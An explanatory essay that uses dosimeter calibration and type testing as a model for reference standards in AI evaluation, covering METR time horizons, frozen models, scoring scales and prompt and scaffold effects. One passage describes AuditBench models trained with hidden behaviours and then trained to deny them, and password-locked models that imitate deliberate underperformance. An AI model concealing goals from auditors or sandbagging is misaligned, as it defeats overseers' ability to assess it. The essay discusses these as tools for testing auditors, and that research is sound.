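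ISO also tells laboratories to treat the coefficients for single photon energies as having no uncertainty. Although the coefficients come from a simulation, this makes sense if the table is seen as part of the definition, because every laboratory that uses it will at least mean the same thing by 5 mSv. ISO calls the resulting reference dose the "conventional quantity value", which is attributed "by agreement". The agreement isn't arbitrary, though. When Topalović, Van Hoey and colleagues simulated the coefficients again in *Re-calculation of air kerma to dose-equivalent conversion coefficients*, most of their results came very close to ISO's.

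A real beam contains a spread of energies, and its coefficient is an average over that spread. No laboratory knows its spectrum perfectly, so the coefficient is uncertain. ISO revised its table in 2019, replacing averages of older single-energy data with values based on spectra measured in Germany. Xu and Zhao applied both tables to the same chamber. For N-100 the chamber's correction factor changed by about 1%, but for N-20, a beam with a mean energy of 16 keV, it rose by 22.7%. Few photons of such low energy reach a depth of 10 mm, and the share that does depends steeply on their energy. Switching tables would make a badge calibrated in that beam appear much less accurate, although neither the badge nor the radiation had changed.

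### Response and calibration factor

The calibration itself takes three steps. The laboratory determines the reference dose H₀ at a point in the beam, puts the badge on its phantom at that point and irradiates it, then compares the badge's reading G with H₀. Two ratios express the result:

Response: R = G / H₀

Calibration factor: N = H₀ / G

The two are reciprocals. ISO calls N a calibration coefficient if it also converts units, for example from counts of light to sieverts. When the dosimeter is later used, the measured dose is N × G.

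Suppose a laboratory gives a badge an air kerma of 4.13 mGy from caesium-137, which would take about 53 minutes at the IAEA's dose rate of 78 micrograys a minute. The reference dose is 4.13 × 1.21, or 5.0 mSv. If the badge reads 4.6 mSv, its response is 4.6 / 5.0 = 0.92 and its calibration factor is 5.0 / 4.6 = 1.09. When the badge later reads 2.3 mSv at work, the service multiplies the reading by 1.09 and records 2.5 mSv.

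The laboratory has to correct the reading before using it in these formulas, and ISO distinguishes two kinds of correction. Some disturbances, such as natural background, add a fixed amount to the reading at any dose, and the laboratory subtracts that amount. Others change the reading by a percentage, and the laboratory corrects for them by multiplying by a factor. If someone treats an additive error as a percentage, the calibration will be right at 5 mSv but wrong at 0.1 mSv.

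The badge's position also matters because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. A badge placed 1 cm too far back at 2.5 m receives about 0.8% less than the intended dose, and at 1 m the same error reduces the dose by about 2%.

### How the uncertainty grows

Laboratories have to state their uncertainties when they seek accreditation, so public documents show how uncertainty grows along the calibration chain. CAI, the Czech accreditation body, published a list of the measurements that one Czech calibration laboratory may offer (CAI, 2022) and later a new version (CAI, 2024). MoIAT, the industry ministry of the United Arab Emirates, publishes a similar list.

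| Measurement | Expanded uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air kerma, Austrian primary standards | 0.8–2.0% | Maringer and Steurer |
| Air kerma in gamma beams, Czech calibration laboratory | 2.1% at best | CAI |
| Hp(10) rate in gamma beams, Czech calibration laboratory | 4.5–5.0% | CAI |
| Hp(10) of a passive badge on the slab, caesium-137 | 6.3% | MoIAT |
| Protection dosimeter in everyday use | Often over 40% | Maringer and Steurer |

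Within the laboratory, uncertainty increases most in the step from air kerma to Hp(10). Independent uncertainties combine as squares, so this step adds an estimated √(4.5² − 2.1²), or about 4%, at the Czech laboratory. That is about twice the contribution of everything above it in the chain. Most of it probably comes from the conversion coefficient, which Xu and Zhao also found to be the largest source of uncertainty in their own measurements.

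The much larger jump in the last row comes mostly from the conditions of use, not from calibration. In use, a dosimeter is exposed to photon energies, angles and temperatures that calibration did not include, and its response varies with all of them.

The reference needs to be much more accurate than the instrument, as the worked example shows. With an uncertainty of 4.5%, the reference dose of 5.0 mSv lies between about 4.8 and 5.2 mSv, so the badge's response lies between 0.88 and 0.96, which means the badge reads low. ISO aims for an uncertainty of 6% to 10% in its reference fields. At 10%, the response could lie between 0.84 and 1.02, and the laboratory could not tell whether the badge was at fault.

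### Small laboratories and low dose rates

The 2019 revision of ISO 4037 defined the reference fields better but made them harder to produce. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, describes a project set up partly for this reason in *Harmonisation, update and implementation of standards related to radiation protection dosimeters*. It says the changes made calibration expensive and labour-intensive. A small laboratory has to show that each X-ray beam matches ISO's specification or pay for spectrum measurements or a special chamber. The standard also lacks data that laboratories want, for example on fields from americium-241, a source of low-energy gamma rays for which ISO gives coefficients only as a rough estimate.

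The other difficulty is that many workers spend their careers in radiation too weak for the calibration standard to cover. ISO's *Radiological protection* (2021), the part of ISO 4037 on calibrating dosimeters, applies only above 1 microgray an hour. Someone who receives 1 mSv evenly over 2,000 working hours is exposed to 0.5 microsieverts an hour, less than half the minimum. Calibrating at such rates would be slow (delivering 4.13 mGy at 1 microgray an hour takes 172 days), and natural background would make up a noticeable part of the reading.

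Laboratories calibrate at dose rates thousands of times higher than many badges encounter in use, and assume that the response stays the same at lower rates. This is usually a safe assumption for a passive badge, because its crystal records the total dose almost regardless of the dose rate. But an electronic dosimeter counts individual pulses and can miss some at high rates, so its response during calibration may differ from its response in use.

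### Four properties of a useful reference field

A reference field has to be stable. Radioactive sources weaken predictably. Caesium-137 loses about 2.3% of its output a year and cobalt-60 about 12%, so a laboratory that measured its beam in January can calculate the dose rate for June. The output of an X-ray tube can drift unpredictably, so laboratories often leave a monitor chamber in the beam to detect changes.

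Other laboratories have to be able to reproduce the calibration field. Xu and Zhao built the N series of X-ray beams in China from ISO's specification, and the mean energies they calculated were within 1.5% of ISO's values. Two laboratories can therefore calibrate badges in nearly the same field without sharing a source or an X-ray tube.

The dose in the beam must also be known independently of the instrument under test. Suppose a laboratory measured that dose with badges of one design instead of an ionisation chamber, then tested another badge of the same design. Any flaw common to the design would cancel out, and the response would be close to 1 even if every badge read 30% low.

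Calibration beams do worst on the fourth property, similarity to the fields people are exposed to at work. The badge on the slab faces a broad, even beam from one direction with a narrow range of energies, whereas a cardiologist's badge receives X-rays scattered from the patient at many energies and angles. Laboratories can build fields that imitate a workplace, but ISO warns that the published coefficients don't apply in such scattered radiation, so the laboratory has to simulate its whole set-up to find the reference dose. These more realistic fields are also harder for others to reproduce. Dosimetry services accept a simple field for routine work. The IAEA considers a single caesium-137 or cobalt-60 source sufficient for periodic calibration with photons, provided that the type test has already covered the other energies.

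## What could serve as the reference standard for an AI evaluation

Like a calibration beam, a reference for AI evaluations would need to be stable and reproducible, have a value known independently of the suite under test, and resemble real use. Evaluators might use human performance, models trained to have a known property, old models that are no longer updated, or an agreed procedure that defines the quantity being measured.

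### Timing people

The best-developed human standard is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

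*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files probably contains a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR used attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. In total, there were more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

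A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the task counts as 76 minutes long, whereas the ordinary average would be 110. The geometric mean gives less weight to a very slow time.

The AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a logistic curve relates its success to task length:

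P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the method appeared, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly h divided by t. On a four-hour task the odds would be 59 to 240, or a 20% chance of success, and on an eight-hour task the chance would be 11%.

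Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew task families at random from the suite, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and refitted the curve. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

These intervals can be very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law set a threshold at 24 hours, METR could not have said whether the model exceeded it. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the task suite has few very long tasks, their lengths are more often guesses, and the model was solving nearly all the tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

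METR has since written harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with 212 days (about 7 months) in the original work. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Human performance is a poor standard once models exceed it, because it cannot separate two models that both do better than the people. A free-air chamber has a comparable limit, since it works for X-rays but not for caesium-137.

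### How much depends on which people

A reference standard based on human completion times depends heavily on who is timed. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance on these problems fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. If the same ratios held everywhere, a time horizon of ten hours for contractors would be between 33 minutes and two hours for maintainers.

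Failed attempts are another problem, because only successes count towards a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That stability helps forecasters, who mostly care about the trend, but a certifier has to compare one model's horizon with a fixed threshold, and the horizon is less reliable than the trend.

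People typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite, but for 29% of the tasks METR had too few valid successes to measure human time and used an expert's value instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that figure and also tests whether human time is a steady measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

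The time a task takes people only loosely predicts whether a model will succeed at it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve can also hide odd patterns. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four, and the curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

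The times people take on tasks satisfy independence better than the other three properties, because they are measured by watching people work, without any AI test. A second laboratory could reproduce them, but this would be expensive. It would have to recruit similar specialists, and two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time. The standard should be fairly stable over a few years, as long as the people work without AI help.

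Similarity to real use is harder to judge. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Those horizons were extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap a tenth as large would still matter to a regulator.

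Human times give METR's suite a unit and its tasks known values. But unlike a dosimeter, the complete suite cannot be checked against a known reference, because nobody has a model whose time horizon is known by other means to be, for example, ten hours.

### Models with planted properties

Analytical chemists check a laboratory by adding a known amount of a substance to a clean sample and asking the laboratory to find it. Evaluators can do something similar by training a known property into a model.

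In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from the openly available Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country. To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. Each planting method was combined with each concealment method, giving four models per behaviour.

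The instrument under test was an AI agent that interrogated each model, using up to 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A second AI judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many passages of raw text for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the model's internal signals, meant to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

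An evaluator might treat 35.5% as the instrument's response, like the badge's 0.92 in the worked example. If so, five independent runs would all miss a planted behaviour 11% of the time (0.645⁵). But 35.5% is an average, and the rate varies widely between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17 of 64. At the second rate, five runs would all miss 21% of the time. With a tool that showed the agent transcripts of automated test conversations, the ranking reversed, with 37 successes for animal welfare and 41 for deference. The instrument's response depends on the behaviour, as a film badge's depends on photon energy, but nobody has a list of behaviours equivalent to the energy scale.

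The response also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. The same tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger concealment training.

This variation raises the question of whether a planted property resembles a natural one. Laboratory medicine calls a reference material commutable if test methods respond to it in the same way as they do to patient samples. Freeze-drying can change a serum so that it gives consistent results with one method and misleading ones with another. The AuditBench models may have the same weakness. Each behaviour came from brief extra training on one theme, whereas a harmful tendency in a commercial model might arise gradually from many sources and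 have no single theme to find. Because tools perform so differently on two kinds of planted model, a certifier cannot assume that either kind predicts their performance on a model whose harmful tendency arose naturally.

Models with planted behaviours do well on stability and reproducibility, since anyone can copy the published weights. They are only partly independent. The trainers know which behaviour they planted without consulting the auditor, but measuring its strength took another evaluation, in which Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model 50 test scenarios and had an AI score the answers.

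The same technique can serve capability tests. Trainers can teach a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then record its score with the password. An evaluator without the password should be able to recover that score by prompting or further training, and any shortfall measures what the suite misses. Such a model imitates one that underperforms deliberately. The trainers still have to measure its true capability by running tasks, but unlike the evaluator, they can use the password to get its full performance.

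A certifier would also need models with nothing planted in them, much as a dosimetry service needs badges kept in a shielded store. An auditor who gets ten guesses at what was planted in a model can be wrong nine times and still succeed, but if nothing was planted, all ten guesses would be false alarms.

### Frozen models and common scales

A simpler reference is an ordinary model with fixed weights. Unlike a radioactive source, the weights do not decay, and two laboratories can use a checksum to confirm that they have the same file. Assigning the model a reference value takes some statistics.

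Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common form, the probability that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

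Suppose that a is 1 and that all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard. On one benchmark, model X completes 73% of the tasks and model Y completes 50%. The log-odds of success are about 1 for X, or ln(0.73/0.27), and 0 for Y, so X is one unit above Y. On a second benchmark, Y again completes 50% and model Z completes 88%, which puts Z two units above Y. Z is therefore one unit above X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark. Y links the scales of the two benchmarks, much as a transfer chamber links air kerma measurements at different laboratories. Epoch AI's capability index uses a related method to link many benchmarks.

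The link holds only if Y has the same ability on both tests. If one test is about chemistry and the other about programming, the calculation still produces a number, but it means little. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format made benchmarks agree more than a shared subject did, which gives some reason for caution here.

A scale of this kind has no fixed zero or unit. In the example, Y, X and Z could be at 0, 1 and 2, or at 100, 101 and 102. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so every predicted success rate stays the same. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing a by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. All these versions fit the test results equally well, so the results cannot show which is right. Nguyen and Fithian's model has the same freedom, so they plot difficulty in standardised units.

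One option is to define the scale by convention. The Celsius scale traditionally puts melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 100. An AI index could likewise set frozen model Y at 0 and frozen model Z at 100, so that a model X halfway between them would score 50. Laboratories could then report comparable numbers, but they would know no more than before about whether a score of 50 is dangerous. They also couldn't call Z "twice as capable" as X, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

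The uncertainty of such a score depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If a model always gets 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong, repeating the test will give 80% every time. But the 95% interval for its accuracy on the larger pool those questions came from is roughly 72% to 88%, and more repeats will not narrow it. NIST's 2026 work on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from expected accuracy on similar questions. A certificate would have to state which of the two it covers.

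Reference models can also become unavailable. When METR moved to its later suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the remaining models were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed significant changes to the connecting software (METR, 2026). The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring, but those intervals were wide and METR made both sets of estimates.

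Open weights would prevent such losses, but some reference models could not be released. A reference is most useful near the threshold, and no responsible body would publish a model known to be just above a threshold for cyberattacks. That model would have to be held securely, and laboratories would send their suites to it. A frozen model also falls behind the frontier. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model that leads today will have about a tenth of the leading horizon in a year.

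The main weakness of a frozen model as a reference standard is that its reference value comes from suites like the one under test. Any flaw they share will cancel out, as it would if badges were calibrated against other badges. Frozen models would work better as check sources, like the small radioactive sources technicians use to confirm that an instrument still gives the same reading as last month. Running the same frozen model before each evaluation would reveal whether someone had changed the software or the scoring, but not whether the analysis had contained a mistake from the start. In March 2026, METR found an error in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements, and later corrected it.

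### Quantities that a procedure defines

Independence is a problem for all these candidates because they are based on the assumption that a true value exists and that someone must find it. Several quantities in commerce and medicine don't require that assumption.

To measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a small force, adds a much larger one, removes the larger one, and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is 100 minus that depth in units of 0.002 mm, so a depth of 0.08 mm gives 60. This procedure defines the hardness, so the 60 is not an estimate of some hidden quantity. A test with a different cone or force would belong to another scale. National institutes keep results comparable by building very exact machines, using them to assign values to steel blocks, and supplying the blocks to workshops,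 which use them to test their own machines. The institutes also measure one another's blocks.

Octane number describes how well petrol resists knocking, a premature explosion in the engine. A technician runs the petrol in a standard one-cylinder engine and compares it with blends of two pure liquids, isooctane, which counts as 100, and heptane, which counts as 0. A petrol that knocks like a blend of 95% isooctane and 5% heptane has an octane number of 95. A second official procedure runs the engine faster with a hotter mixture and gives the same petrol a number of about 85. Both numbers are valid as long as the label names the method. Similarly, one foundation's puzzle benchmark gave the same model two very different scores depending on the connecting software, and the foundation could treat them as scores on two named scales.

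The World Health Organization's international units are the closest parallel to what AI evaluation needs. The strength of many vaccines, hormones and clotting factors depends on biological activity that nobody can infer from their weight. The organisation therefore keeps ampoules of a reference standard, all filled from a single batch, and declares how many units each contains. A manufacturer tests its product against the standard. If half as much of the product has the same effect, the product contains twice as many units per gram. Before the ampoules run out, laboratories in several countries test a replacement batch against the old one, and the organisation assigns the new batch a value that keeps the unit the same size.

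A reference standard for an AI evaluation would need a written procedure that fixes the tasks, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, along with reference points and a custodian to maintain them. One untested option is to save copies of a single model at intervals during its training. The copies would form a graded series, like the blends of heptane and isooctane used to rate fuel, and a laboratory could report which copy succeeded as often as the model under test. The custodian would hold the series and compare each new set of tasks with the old one in several laboratories before switching over.

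An AI reference standard would face two difficulties that octane rating does not. First, a model can learn published tasks, whereas a refinery can't use the published octane procedure to pass petrol that knocks just as much. The custodian would therefore have to keep some tasks secret and replace them as they become less useful. Second, the score would have to reflect what happens in real use. Octane number is accepted because fuels that knock in the test engine also tend to knock in cars. A defined cyber score would need the same kind of evidence, most plausibly from controlled trials with human attackers.

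| Candidate | Stable | Reproducible elsewhere | Known without the suite | Similar to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed people | For some years | At high cost, with similar recruits | Yes for tasks, no for models | In part |
| Planted models | Yes | Yes, from copied weights | The property, but not its strength | Doubtful |
| Frozen ordinary models | Yes | Only with access to the weights | No | At first, then less each year |
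| Agreed procedure | Until tasks leak | If the specification is complete | By definition | Needs separate evidence |

A certification scheme could combine several of these standards. It could define its scale by procedure, use frozen models to check laboratories against each other, use planted models to estimate how often a test suite misses something, and use timed human attempts at the tasks to show legislators roughly what a score means.

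### Whether any of this is measurement

Some critics would say that such a scheme produces numbers without measuring anything. Psychologists and physicists had this argument after the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee in 1932 on whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the committee, held that measurement rests on operations like laying two rods end to end, which have no equivalent for sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in 1946 that any consistent rule for assigning numbers is a measurement, but that different rules support different conclusions. An ordinal scale gives only order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences have equal meaning, and on a ratio scale, such as length, equal ratios do too.

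In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) applies the stricter standard to AI. Saying that progress is speeding up, or that one model was a big leap, requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks measure things related to capability, but the same gain in score may reflect more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example, and it comes from the measure with the most natural unit.

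Sometimes models cannot even be ranked by capability. Suppose three models take three tests. From best to worst, the order is X, Y, Z on the first test; Y, Z, X on the second; and Z, X, Y on the third. X beats Y on two of the three tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. If "more capable" means winning most of the tests, no single number per model can represent it here.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists such incomplete and circular orderings among the obstacles, but argues that they are a reason to adopt measurement theory. Under the theory, evaluators must state what relation their numbers represent and test whether it behaves consistently. If "at least as capable on these tasks" is transitive and holds up in repeated tests, an ordinal scale exists for those tasks; otherwise, evaluators need several scales. Perrier only outlines this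 programme and doesn't measure a real model, but the approach makes part of a philosophical dispute testable in a laboratory.

Others make the case from practice, pointing out that AI researchers often compare two systems without asking whether the gap between them exceeds the test's resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. An engineer who reports a length knows this limit for the instrument used, and metrology has routines for handling it that do not depend on settling what intelligence is. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls for better metrology in AI risk assessment, partly because smaller uncertainties would reduce the need for large safety margins. Its contributors included a researcher from LNE, France's national metrology laboratory.

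The critics are right about capability in general, but a certifier can often manage with less than a full measurement of it. The official vocabulary of metrology classes Rockwell hardness and octane number as ordinal, and buyers and sellers rely on them daily. To apply a threshold, a certifier only needs to know which side of it a model falls on. The share of specified tasks that a model completes is a frequency with a true zero, and a laboratory can measure it in the ordinary sense. Lewis's objection applies when someone treats that share as an amount of capability.

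If the reference standard only ranks models, a certifier can't calculate an equivalent of a dosimeter's response, which is a ratio, because ratios of ordinal numbers are meaningless. A safety margin of two is meaningless for the same reason. The certifier could instead report how often the suite puts a model on the wrong side of the line, which requires reference models whose side is already known. If a suite correctly places all 20 dangerous models it is tested on, the certifier can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below 14%, assuming that the 20 are a fair sample. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 models, more than five times as many as AuditBench contains, and each would need evidence as direct as trials with people that it belonged above the line.

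## Type testing: how far the reading may move when conditions change

Calibration establishes a dosimeter's reading in one well-known beam, often the 662 keV gamma rays of caesium-137 arriving from straight ahead. At work, the badge measures other radiation, such as 50 keV X-rays that reach a radiographer from the side. A type test measures how much the response changes.

The testing institute first fixes reference conditions for everything that could affect the reading, including photon energy, angle, dose rate, temperature and humidity. It measures the response there (R₀), changes one influence quantity while keeping the others where they were, and measures the response again (R). The result is the relative response:

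r = R / R₀

Suppose a badge has a response of 0.92 in caesium-137 radiation and 0.69 in 48 keV X-rays. Its relative response to the X-rays is 0.69 / 0.92, or 0.75. Dividing by the caesium-137 response, R₀, removes the error that calibration already corrects, so a badge that reads 8% low under all conditions has a relative response of 1.

The institute has to test energy and angle together, because they interact. Low-energy photons that arrive at 60 degrees pass through more of the badge's casing than photons from straight ahead, so fewer of them reach the detector. A badge can be accurate at 48 keV from the front and at 662 keV from the side, yet read far too low at 48 keV from the side.

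If a dosimetry service knew the conditions in which a worker received a dose, it could correct for them:

dose = N × (reading − D) / r

Here N is the calibration factor, D is the sum of additive errors such as natural background, and r is the product of the relative responses for all the influence quantities. With N at 1.09 and r at 0.75, a reading of 3.1 mSv that includes 0.1 mSv of background gives a dose of about 4.4 mSv. But a service that uses simple badges rarely knows the energy and angle of the radiation that reached a particular worker, so it leaves r out and records 3.3 mSv. The limits in a type test cap the error from leaving r out.

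### Where the limits come from

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. *Radiation protection instrumentation* (2020), IEC 62387, covers passive badges. IEC 61526:2024 covers electronic dosimeters, and *Radiation protection instrumentation* (2026) is its amended version. For Hp(10), both standards require the relative response to stay between 0.71 and 1.67 as photon energy and angle vary. The limits for non-linearity, the change in response as the dose or dose rate rises, are 0.87 and 1.18.

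*Performance assessment of commonly used active radiation protection dosimeters* (Vlahović, Kržanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limits of 0.71 and 1.67 come from allowing the calibration factor to vary by ±40%. The response is the reciprocal of that factor, so a factor of 1.4 corresponds to a response of 1/1.4, or 0.71, and a factor of 0.6 to 1/0.6, or 1.67. Likewise, the limits of 0.87 and 1.18 are 1/1.15 and 1/0.85, which allow the factor to vary by ±15%.

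If energy and angle are the only sources of error, a recorded dose of 10 mSv means a true dose between 6 and 14 mSv. A true dose of 10 mSv can produce a reading between 7.1 and 16.7 mSv, so a badge may overstate a dose by much more than it may understate it. These margins are wide for a reading with legal consequences. A worker who has received 21 mSv, just over the European annual limit, could have 15 mSv on record from a badge that passed its type test. Vlahović and colleagues consider the margins sufficient for most routine work, since the reading only estimates effective dose, which itself only approximates the risk.

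A dosimeter has to meet the limits only over its rated range, so IEC sets a minimum range to prevent manufacturers from declaring a uselessly small one. For Hp(10), the minimum photon energy range is 20 to 150 keV for workplaces with low-energy X-rays, such as hospital diagnostic departments, and 80 keV to 1.25 MeV for industry. In both cases the angle range extends to 60 degrees either side of straight ahead. If a single energy range had to cover both kinds of workplace, a factory would have to pay for low-energy performance it never uses. IEC also allows wider ranges where the workplace needs them, for example at reactors that emit 6 MeV photons.

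### What seven laboratories found

The European metrology project GuideRadPROS is examining whether the standards still suit modern instruments. As part of it, Vlahović and colleagues collected the results of tests that seven calibration laboratories ran on 32 active dosimeters, including older models still in use. Twenty-six were area monitors, which measure the radiation at a place, and only six were personal dosimeters, covering four designs.

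The laboratories tested beyond the industrial minimum range. They used photon energies from 33 keV to 1.25 MeV and turned the personal dosimeters up to 75 degrees. They varied the dose rate from 3 microsieverts an hour to 2 sieverts an hour for the personal dosimeters and to 7 sieverts an hour for the area monitors. They also exposed some instruments to the same radiation on five consecutive days to see whether the readings drifted.

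Most instruments met the limits within the industrial range. At 33 and 48 keV, several personal dosimeters read too low, but mostly at energies their manufacturers had not claimed to cover. The two designs intended for low energies did well from the front, but at these energies they met the limits only up to about 45 degrees, short of the standard's 60. Two units of another design became inaccurate at the lowest dose rates, possibly because their displays were too coarse.

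A type test would not have detected some of the failures. One personal dosimeter read far too low at energies within its specification, while another unit of the same design was satisfactory. Two area monitors read 59% and 48% low at 33 keV, which was within their specifications. Vlahović and colleagues suspect ageing electronics or, in one case, leaking gas, so they recommend verifying individual instruments in addition to type testing.

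They also propose dividing dosimeters into two accuracy classes. Class B would keep today's limits, while class A dosimeters would have to stay between 0.83 and 1.25 for energy and angle (±20% in the calibration factor) and between 0.91 and 1.11 for non-linearity. Class A would suit work such as comparing laboratories, where the current margins are too wide. Three of the six personal dosimeters met the class A limits for energy within the industrial range, and three met those for non-linearity. Six instruments are too few to justify a new standard, and the researchers want a larger sample.

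### Conditions that change an AI score

A type test for an evaluation suite needs its own list of influence quantities. A reasonable first version contains prompt wording, the software around the model, its tools, its token or time budget, random sampling, the scorer, and the language of the tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats prompt formats and inference settings as part of what an evaluation measures, which is a good reason to specify them. Researchers have recently measured the effects of several other quantities on this list.

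Wording can decide whether a model gets a question right. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rephrased 1,500 benchmark problems about 20 times each and used another model to discard versions whose correct answer had changed. They tested eight open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. One of them, Phi-4, scored 93.4% on school mathematics problems with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one wording, but only 38.2% under all of them. For example, it correctly added up the thickness of four books in one problem, but when the researchers rephrased the problem as a string of questions, it replied that it had too little information.

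A laboratory would not get the 38.2% from one unlucky choice of wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), yet would average 95% on any one set of versions. For a type test, the institute should reword the whole suite several times and compare the total scores.

*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models write, tried five rewordings of its prompt. The most affected model, Mistral Large 4, scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings, so its relative response ranged from 1.02 to 1.54. The effect isn't always large. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised hacking), found that paraphrasing each prompt changed some metrics but not the main conclusions.

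Changing the scaffold around the model can have a larger effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the same model was tested with different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On another coding benchmark, GPT-5 scored 46% with a specialised scaffold and 12% with a general-purpose one.

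*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar pattern on the leaderboard of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. A model's scores typically spread over 15.6 percentage points between scaffolds, compared with 5.4 points between repeat submissions with the same scaffold. Different teams submitted these entries, so differences in skill and effort may explain some of the spread.

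A controlled experiment found a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The scaffold and model effects are larger than these shares make them look. If half the runs succeed, they correspond to typical shifts of nearly 3 percentage points for the scaffold and about 8 for the model. All three scaffolds were designed for coding, so the experiment covered a narrower range than the one where GPT-5 lost 34 points. A dosimeter would similarly seem insensitive to photon energy if a laboratory tested it only with caesium-137 and cobalt-60.

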